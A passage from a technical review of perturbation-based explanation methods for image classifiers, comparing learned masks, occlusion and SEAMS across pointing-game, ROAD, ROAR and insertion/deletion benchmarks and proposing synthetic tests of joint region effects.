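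They tested the idea on 2,966 handwritten digits from MNIST, using the same cropping score. For preservation at a map threshold of 0.4, the two methods were close: the ordinary generative fill scored −0.440 and the knockoffs scored −0.418. At 0.6, the knockoffs were clearly better, scoring −0.363 compared with −0.167 for the generative fill. But most of this advantage came from the digits 0, 3 and 8, and the generative fill did slightly better on most of the others.

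The knockoffs worked well when they looked like a complementary digit. When an 8 replaced a 3, for example, the mask could mark the strokes that distinguish the two. They failed when the knockoff of a 3 was another typical 3. The second property allows this, because a knockoff may repeat information already in the original. The approach is promising for pairs of similar digits, but Popescu and colleagues had not yet tried it on photographs.

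#### Dependence on a second model

*Activation-Deactivation* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that generative infill adds another black-box model to the explanation. When a region's effect changes with the infill network, it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the classifier. Chang and colleagues concede that their results can only be as good as the generative model, though they expect such models to improve. Phang and colleagues found that generated content didn't improve their masking network's localisation.

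Generative models have improved a great deal since 2018, and *Activation-Deactivation* notes that newer infill methods use diffusion models, which create pictures by removing noise in many small steps. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to test existing explanations. Its design shows why diffusion would be difficult to use with learned masks. It fills whole patches of 16 by 16 pixels because the model fills isolated pixels poorly, and it selects classes that the model can draw. It also never fills more than half of the picture, because beyond that the model often produces the classifier's second-choice class by adding another object. A preservation mask that keeps 5% of a picture would require the model to generate the other 95%.

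The computation required is another obstacle. With the eight masks per batch that Popescu and colleagues used, 300 batches require 2,400 fills for a single explanation, and a diffusion model normally needs many passes per fill.

Other recent work uses infill without learning a mask. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) replaces parts of ecological images with realistic content to see how predictions change. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) adds infill to LIME, a method that switches segments of a picture on and off at random and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. The infill comes from the inpainting network LaMa, and the user can extend the hidden area beyond the segment. This margin could remove traces of an object's edge from which LaMa might rebuild the object.

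### A replacement made from the picture itself

SEAMS, the method in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, doesn't need a generative network. It mixes the original picture $x_0$ with two altered copies of it:

$$\hat{x} = m\,x_0 + m_d\,x_{\text{dist}} + m_b\,x_{\text{blur}}, \qquad m_d = \min(1-m,\, \alpha), \qquad m_b = 1 - m - m_d$$

The distractor $x_{\text{dist}}$ is a heavily distorted copy of the picture, which SEAMS makes by rotating, swirling and recolouring it and covering parts of it with grey rectangles. The other copy, $x_{\text{blur}}$, is strongly blurred. The three weights add up to 1 at every pixel, and $\alpha$ is again the budget for the visible area. At a budget of 0.25, a fully hidden pixel is 25% distractor and 75% blur, while a pixel that is 90% visible gets the remaining 10% from the distractor.

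The blur keeps the rough layout of the scene and avoids the artifacts that large empty areas can cause. The distractor is meant to stop the search from relying on colours and textures that survive the blur, but its share shrinks with the budget. At the final average of about 0.017 for class probabilities, a hidden pixel is more than 98% blur, so the distractor can do little to hide the remaining evidence.

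The same masks gave very different results on a plain grey background:

| Class probability with the mask applied | Grey background | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten pictures | 0.682 | 0.934 |
| Spaniel | 0.341 | 0.932 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 0.261 | 1.000 |
| Carousel | 0.967 | 0.968 |

*What Pixels Are Enough?* attributes the gap to the masks' reliance on the blurred context, and cautions that a mask is sufficient only with the composite used in the search. The choice between grey and blur hardly matters for the carousel, but the coucal's kept pixels are far from sufficient on grey. They may work jointly with the blurred surroundings, or the blurred picture alone might be nearly enough. Running the classifier on the fully blurred picture would help distinguish these cases.

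## How well learned masks do in tests

Testing whether learned masks account for joint effects requires images in which the regions that work together are known beforehand. Most published tests instead check whether a heatmap falls on the object that people have labelled, or track the class score as pixels are removed or added in order of importance. Fong and Vedaldi ran both kinds of test in 2017 and also compared learned masks directly with single-region occlusion. The 2019 paper on extremal perturbations and the newer tables from 2025 and 2026 don't include that comparison.

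### Learned masks against occlusion in 2017

In one test, Fong and Vedaldi measured how small a box they could blur to suppress the classifier's prediction. They rescaled each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, kept the part above a threshold, drew the tightest box around it and blurred everything inside. They repeated this for eleven thresholds and recorded the smallest box that lowered GoogLeNet's class probability 80%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the way to its value for a fully blurred image. Learned masks gave the smallest boxes on average at all four levels.

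Blurring a box hides several regions at once, so this test can detect their joint effect, but the box also hides whatever lies between them, as a large occluding square does. The test also suits learned masks unusually well because it measures GoogLeNet's probability after blurring part of the picture, and the search for the mask had already repeated that step a few hundred times.

The localisation test uses boxes that people drew around the main object in about 50,000 ImageNet pictures. Fong and Vedaldi tried three ways of cutting off a heatmap before fitting a box to it, and tuned each cut-off on separate pictures. The table gives the percentage of boxes that overlapped too little with the human ones:

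| Method | Cut at a fixed value | Cut by share of total intensity | Cut at a multiple of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask, settings chosen for this test | 44.0 | 43.1 | 43.2 |
| Learned mask, standard settings | 48.4 | 46.1 | 46.0 |
| Occlusion | 51.2 | 49.4 | 48.6 |
| Gradient | 46.0 | 43.9 | 41.7 |
| Excitation backprop | 46.1 | 38.7 | 39.0 |

The masks in the top row beat occlusion by 5 to 7 percentage points, but they were optimized to suppress GoogLeNet's five most probable classes at once. Fong and Vedaldi chose this setting because it makes the masks cover more of the object. With the standard settings, which appear only in their supplement, the advantage shrinks to about 3 points.

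Even the comparison with occlusion makes the masks look better than they are, because occlusion did so badly. In Dabkowski and Gal's version of the test, a box that always covered the central half of the picture had an error of 46.3%, which is lower than any of the occlusion results and about the same as the masks' results with standard settings.

#### The pointing game

Occlusion came out ahead in the pointing game, which Fong and Vedaldi ran on about 20,000 pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that often contain several kinds of object. A method scores a hit for a class if the strongest point of its heatmap lies on an object of that class. A picture counts as difficult if the objects of that class cover less than a quarter of it and at least one other class is present.

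| Method | Hits, all pictures (%) | Hits, difficult pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the picture | 27.93 | 17.86 |
| Gradient | 36.40 | 28.21 |
| Learned mask | 37.49 | 30.64 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.10 | 30.59 |
| Smallest effective random circle | 42.31 | 33.87 |
| Occlusion with constant-colour squares | 44.50 | 36.45 |
| Occlusion with blurred circles | 45.41 | 37.45 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 50.95 | 41.99 |

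(The supplement gives the masks 36.40% and 28.21% with standard settings. Those are exactly the gradient's results, so they may be a copying error.)

Fong and Vedaldi had not expected their masks to do well, because a deletion mask is meant to pick out the smallest decisive part of an object, or a misleading cue beside it, and neither has to be where the label is. They also cite the masks' trouble with very small objects.

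Fong and Vedaldi designed two of the occlusion variants to find out whether the idea or its execution was at fault. For the random circles, they blurred 784 circles of different sizes and positions, one at a time, kept the 10% that lowered the score most, and pointed at the centre of the smallest one. Like mask learning, this method searches for a small region with a large effect, but it doesn't use gradients. It beat the learned masks, and they conclude that the principle is sound "even if our implementation struggles on this task". The circles had some advantage, since their sizes and vertical positions followed those of real COCO objects.

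Many cells of a learned mask end up at exactly the same extreme value, which rarely happens with the other methods. The mask then has no single strongest point, so Fong and Vedaldi averaged the positions of the tied points. This matters for joint effects because if a mask correctly hides two robins at opposite ends of a branch, the average can land on the branch between them and count as a miss.

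The methods also used different class scores, since the occlusion maps recorded drops in the raw score while the masks lowered the softmax probability. If hiding one of two birds barely changes the probability only because the softmax has levelled off, hiding either bird still lowers the raw score, so occlusion finds both. Some of the joint effects that a mask has to search for may therefore not have existed for occlusion. In any case, the pointing game requires only one correct point, so a method scores no higher for finding a combination of regions.

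### The spoon in the chocolate sauce

The most convincing result in the 2017 paper comes from a check on a single photograph, labelled "chocolate sauce". The learned mask marked a spoon, although one would expect the jar of sauce to matter more. When Fong and Vedaldi hid each object by hand, hiding the spoon lowered the class probability more than hiding the jar. They suggest that ImageNet's chocolate sauce pictures contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the ones they looked at, though they give no count.

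The manual check confirms the finding about how the classifier responds to that picture, but the explanation based on the training data is only a plausible guess. The finding also isn't evidence about joint effects, because the check hid the spoon and the jar separately, and occluding a suitable square could have revealed the same thing. A third run with both hidden would have measured their joint effect.

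*What Pixels Are Enough?* gives another example with chocolate sauce, using a picture of an ice-cream sundae. A small vision transformer gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. When SEAMS searched for pixels that preserve each probability, the mask for ice cream marked the white scoop and the one for chocolate sauce marked the brown drizzle. So a mask for chocolate sauce can mark the sauce itself, at least with a different network and picture from the earlier example.

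In one of two larger studies using their masks, Fong and Vedaldi compared the mask values around the eyes and feet in 3,558 pictures of animals from 76 classes. On average, the masks hid the eyes more than the feet in every class, by a wide margin for tigers and a very small one for bison. This fits the idea that the network recognises animals by their faces. But part of the difference may come from position, since the search starts from a circle in the centre of the picture and feet are often near the bottom.

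The other study used adversarial examples. A classifier given only the learned masks distinguished adversarial images from clean ones with 93.6% accuracy, much better than with other heatmaps. Applying the mask to an adversarial image restored the network's original top class in about 41% of 5,000 cases. Both studies show that the masks carry information about the network, but neither separates the effect of a combination of regions from the effects of the individual regions.

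### Later tests against object labels

In 2019 Fong and colleagues returned to the pointing game with their fixed-size masks. They used COCO again, along with PASCAL VOC, an older collection with fewer classes. The table gives the percentage of hits over all pictures:

| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the picture | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
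| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

The extremal masks scored 0.7 to 2.5 points higher than RISE in all four columns, but lower than Grad-CAM in three. Grad-CAM needs a single backward pass, whereas Fong and colleagues learned four masks of different sizes for each class in a picture. They did not include occlusion, which won in 2017, so it is unknown whether the new masks would have beaten it.

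The single point used in the test was the maximum of a blurred sum of the masks at four sizes. The sum favours regions that the four masks share, so the test can't detect when the best small mask keeps one region and the best larger mask keeps two others. These were also preservation masks, which can keep only one of two robins in an image and still score a hit.

Karimzadeh and colleagues tested their outlines in 2025 on 100 pictures from COCO and 100 from ImageNet. One of their measures is the share of a heatmap's total intensity that falls inside the labelled object. They compared the outlines with extremal perturbations on ResNet-50 and on DINO, a vision transformer that learned its features without labels:

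| Method | COCO, ResNet-50 | COCO, DINO | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 0.602 | 0.652 | 0.779 | 0.814 |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.514 | 0.538 | 0.806 | 0.758 |

The outlines did better in three of the four comparisons. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in all four, but both methods were run on the same pictures, so a paired analysis might show clearer differences. When measured by the share of the most important pixels that lie inside the object, the outlines did better on COCO and worse on ImageNet.

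Karimzadeh and colleagues also measured faithfulness, meaning how well a heatmap predicts the drop in the classifier's output when its highlighted parts disappear. In their main table, the outlines score 0.045 on DINO and extremal perturbations score −0.052, and they present the positive value as a strength of their method. In their appendix, the same scores are −0.033 and 0.010, which reverses the order, and both confidence intervals include zero. The experiment therefore doesn't show that either method is more faithful on DINO. It also couldn't test whether a method finds distant regions that work together, because the ImageNet pictures were chosen to contain a single object.

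As with Dabkowski and Gal's boxes, a good score on these tests shows only that a method tends to find objects, which doesn't mean it explains the classifier. If a network recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon, a mask that correctly marks the spoon can count as an error.

### Does the mask depend on the network?

A heatmap can look sensible just because it follows the edges in the picture, whatever the network has learned. To check for this, researchers replace the network's trained weights with random ones and see whether the heatmap changes. Fong and colleagues did this with VGG16, layer by layer from last to first, using the hybrid objective. The masks changed visibly, but Fong and colleagues show this only in pictures.

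*What Pixels Are Enough?* reports numbers for the same check. It compared its masks for a trained network with those for a fully random one on 100 ImageNet pictures. The overlap (the area both masks mark divided by the area either marks) was only 0.042 and the correlation was 0.278, so the masks are not simply edge detectors.

This is a minimum requirement and is unrelated to joint effects. Occlusion should also pass, since it works only by running the network on altered pictures.

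Agreement between repeated runs is more informative:

| Masks for the class probability | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same network (ViT-S/16), different random seeds | 0.617 | 0.841 |
| Same network (ConvNeXt-Tiny), different random seeds | 0.601 | 0.836 |
| ViT-S/16 against ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.127 | 0.266 |

For two masks of equal size, an overlap of 0.617 means that they share about 76% of their pixels, and 0.127 means about 23%. (The runs on one network all share the same starting mask, as noted earlier.)

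*What Pixels Are Enough?* interprets the low overlap between the two networks' masks as a sign that the networks rely on different evidence. That may be right, but if a picture contains several sufficient regions, both networks could also respond to all of them while the two searches find different ones. In the photograph of two robins, one mask might keep the left bird and the other the right, with no overlap, even if the networks were identical.

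An experiment in the paper's appendix helps to choose between these explanations. It keeps the 10% of pixels that a mask ranks highest, fills in the rest from their surroundings and shows the result to both networks. With masks learned on ViT-S/16, the class probability averaged 58.8% on that network and 53.6% on ConvNeXt-Tiny. With masks learned on ConvNeXt-Tiny, it averaged 67.7% on that network and 60.3% on ViT-S/16. Most of the evidence found for one network thus also worked for the other, which makes it less likely that the two rely on entirely separate evidence. However, randomly scattered pixels gave 43.9% on ConvNeXt-Tiny and 51.6% on ViT-S/16, so the masks account for only part of these probabilities.

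In 2017 Fong and Vedaldi had the opposite impression. Judging by eye, they thought their masks for AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet generally marked the same or similar parts of a picture. The two findings are compatible, because coarse, smooth masks can differ less than masks with a separate value for each pixel.

### Removing and restoring pixels in order

Insertion and deletion curves come closer to measuring joint effects because they change many regions at once. Insertion adds pixels in order of importance, and deletion usually removes them in the same order. If the ranking is good, the class score rises early during insertion and falls early during deletion.

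We can work out both for the two robins and the branch, where $f = 0.9(a + b - ab) + 0.1c$. The table gives the average of the three scores after each step:

| Ranking | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C: both birds first | 0.933 | 0.367 |
| A, C, B: one bird, then the branch | 0.967 | 0.633 |
| C, A, B: the branch first, as occlusion ranks it | 0.700 | 0.600 |

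Occlusion's ranking does badly in insertion and not much better in deletion, so the curves reflect the joint effect of the birds. But no ranking is best at both. The best ranking for insertion puts one bird first and then the branch, since a second bird adds nothing, while the best for deletion puts both birds first. A method that searches for a sufficient region should therefore do well in insertion but can do poorly in deletion even when it makes no mistake.

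The curves can't show whether a method found regions that work together or averaged each region's effect, though. In this example, Shapley values also rank both birds first and earn the same scores as a search that found the pair. Each group in a ranking also contains the smaller groups before it, so a ranking can't include both the best single region and the best pair in the earlier picture, where the pair leaves that region out. A method that learns a separate mask for each size can find both, but converting its masks into a ranking loses one of them.

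#### The 2026 results

*What Pixels Are Enough?* compares SEAMS with nine other methods. These are some of its results for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. DAVE, integrated gradients and LeGrad produce heatmaps without searching for a mask.

| Method | Pixel deletion, least important first (higher is better) | Top 10% kept, ROAD (higher is better) | Top 20% kept, ROAD (higher is better) | Most important removed first, ROAD (lower is better) |
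|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1 | 74.2 | 80.2 | 39.7 |
| iGOS++ | 59.3 | 42.8 | 67.5 | 27.4 |
| Extremal perturbations | 55.7 | 23.7 | 47.7 | 44.4 |
| DAVE | 61.9 | 56.4 | 70.7 | 64.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 54.0 | 51.0 | 75.3 | 51.2 |
| LeGrad | 56.4 | 26.0 | 53.4 | 23.2 |

SEAMS leads clearly in the first three columns, and the pattern is similar on a second transformer. The ten methods don't include occlusion, so the table can't show whether learned masks reveal anything that testing single regions would miss.

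The version of pixel deletion in the first column removes the least important pixels first, so at each step the most important pixels are still visible and the rest have the average colour. An insertion test with the same fill produces the same pictures in the opposite order. SEAMS also leads in the paper's insertion test, with 64.9 against 53.2 for iGOS++, but this adds little independent evidence because both tests measure whether the most important pixels are enough for the classifier.

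In the last column, where the most important pixels are removed first, SEAMS comes fourth of the ten methods. *What Pixels Are Enough?* explains that methods score better on this test when they concentrate importance in few pixels. The robin example suggests that SEAMS may also score lower because it looks for pixels that preserve the prediction, so it can mark one bird and ignore the other. When the marked bird is removed, the probability stays high because the other is still visible. iGOS++ also requires that hiding its region destroy the prediction, and it does much better in this column.

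SEAMS therefore does best on the tests that match its own objective, as the 2017 masks did on the test with the smallest boxes. These results still have some value, because a method can do poorly even at the task it was designed for. Extremal perturbations, for example, also search for a sufficient region but score far lower. The table is, however, a poor guide to which method best explains the classifier in general.

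#### Filling the holes, and retraining

ROAD estimates each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise, rather than filling it with grey. This is meant to make the edited images more like those the network was trained on. As with generated content, the fill can restore information that was supposed to be removed.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* reports a control that shows how strong this effect is. On 100 pictures with ViT-S/16, keeping 10% of the pixels gave these average class probabilities:

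| Pixels kept | Class probability (%) |
|---|---|
| Chosen by SEAMS | 58.8 |
| Scattered at random | 51.6 |
| Chosen by integrated gradients | 28.3 |
| A box in the centre | 13.5 |

Random pixels did almost twice as well as those chosen by integrated gradients. ROAD can interpolate most of the picture when the kept pixels are spread evenly over it, but when they form a compact region, areas further away have no kept pixels nearby to interpolate from. This probably explains much of the low score for extremal perturbations in the main comparison (23.7%), since the method is designed to produce smooth, compact masks. The score may reflect the shape of the masks more than the choice of regions.

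ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", removes the pixels that a method marks as important from both the training and test pictures, trains a new classifier on the altered training pictures, and measures how far accuracy falls. The new classifier was trained on pictures with holes, so their unfamiliarity no longer affects its predictions.

But ROAR then measures what a new classifier can learn from the remaining pixels, not what the original one used. Suppose every picture of a robin contained two birds and the masks always marked just one. A new classifier could learn from the other bird, and the test would rate the marked bird as unimportant. Jethani and colleagues pointed out that the shape of the removed regions can also reveal the class. Retraining is a further disadvantage for measuring joint effects, because $J$ compares several responses of one fixed classifier and each round of retraining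 produces a different one.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* also attacks the marked pixels instead of removing them. It lets an adversarial attack change only the top 5% of pixels and counts how often the prediction changes. At the same attack strength on ViT-B/16, the attack succeeded on 85.2% of pictures for SEAMS and 98.8% for integrated gradients. The paper treats the lower rate as a sign of stable evidence. But a higher rate could also be the better result, since changing the pixels a prediction depends on should easily overturn it. The result is hard to use without agreement on which reading is right.

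#### Why fewer steps gave a better score

In the benchmark, SEAMS took about 49 seconds per picture with 500 optimisation steps, compared with 40 for extremal perturbations, 22 for iGOS++ and about one for integrated gradients. A shorter search turned out to be better in one respect:

| SEAMS on 100 pictures | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per picture | 4.9 | 49.4 |
| Pixel deletion, least important first | 64.9 | 68.3 |
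| Top 10% kept, ROAD | 79.6 | 73.1 |
| Top 20% kept, ROAD | 83.4 | 80.1 |

According to the paper, a longer search makes the mask sparser, so it ranks fewer pixels. A test that keeps a fixed 10% of the pixels then has to take the remainder from outside the mask. If the mask keeps 2% of the picture, four-fifths of the pixels in the test come from outside it, and the score mostly measures how those pixels are ordered. Testing the mask as a combination would mean keeping exactly the pixels it selects and running the classifier once.

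For each picture, the benchmark runs SEAMS three times and takes the median of the three values at each pixel. This removes noise if the runs agree. But if a picture showed three robins and each run kept a different one, every bird would have the values 1, 0 and 0. The median would be 0, so the combined mask would keep none of them. This is probably rare, since the runs agreed fairly well in practice. Even so, the benchmark scores a region that none of the runs tested.

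SEAMS's lead also varies with the network and the pictures. On ViT-B/16, it scored 68.1 in pixel deletion, while SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, scored 40.2. With ConvNeXt-Small on photographs of premature infants' eyes, the scores were 65.9 and 62.8, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### What a decisive test would need

All of these tests use photographs, for which nobody knows the correct mask in advance. The alternative is to build images around a planted rule that makes the class depend on several regions together. For example, XAI-TRIS has an XOR ("exclusive or") task in which the class depends on whether two features match or differ, so neither feature alone predicts the class.

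XOR sounds like the ideal test of the 2017 claim, but it isn't the case in which occlusion fails. Suppose a perfect classifier gives the correct class a probability of 1 when it sees both features and 0.5 when either is missing:

| Visible features | Probability |
|---|---|
| both | 1 |
| only A, or only B | 0.5 |
| neither | 0.5 |

Hiding A lowers the probability by 0.5, and so does hiding B, so occlusion finds both features even though their joint effect is −0.5. A method that starts from an empty picture and adds features one at a time has more trouble, because neither feature raises the probability on its own. XOR is therefore a good test for greedy selection and for preservation masks, which have to keep both features. A deletion mask only has to hide one of them, so a benchmark whose answer marks both would count a correct deletion mask as half wrong.

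A test can distinguish learned masks from occlusion only if the rule defining the class includes redundant evidence, as in the photograph of two robins. For example, the class could be present whenever at least one of two marks is visible. Adding a third feature with a small effect of its own, like the branch, would also reveal where greedy removal fails.

A harder rule would use four parts and require either both A and B, or both C and D, for the class to be present. The smallest regions whose removal destroys the class then contain one part from each pair, so there are four correct answers, while the smallest sufficient regions are the two pairs. A fair score would accept any correct answer for the mask's objective, instead of comparing every mask with one fixed map.

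The classifier would also have to respond sensibly to missing parts. FunnyBirds, a benchmark of artificial birds built from separate parts, suggests how to arrange this, since researchers can redraw a bird without a wing instead of covering the wing with grey. Five removable parts give only 32 combinations, so researchers could run the classifier on all of them, calculate every joint effect exactly and check whether the classifier has learned the planted rule.

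None of the four papers with benchmark results above used pictures like these. The nearest evidence comes from two studies already described. Jethani and colleagues used planted rules, but with systems that trained the predictor together with the mask. Shitole and colleagues used photographs and found small sufficient regions that I-GOS had missed.

A similar check on photographs would take little compute if the regions were large. With ten segments, a fast classifier could score every combination in about a second. One could then learn a mask with one value per segment, using the same replacement image, and count how often it matches the best combination of the same size. Repeating the search from several starting masks would show how much the result depends on the start. One could test occlusion and greedy removal the same way. Learned masks should have the advantage on pictures with the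 largest positive joint effects.
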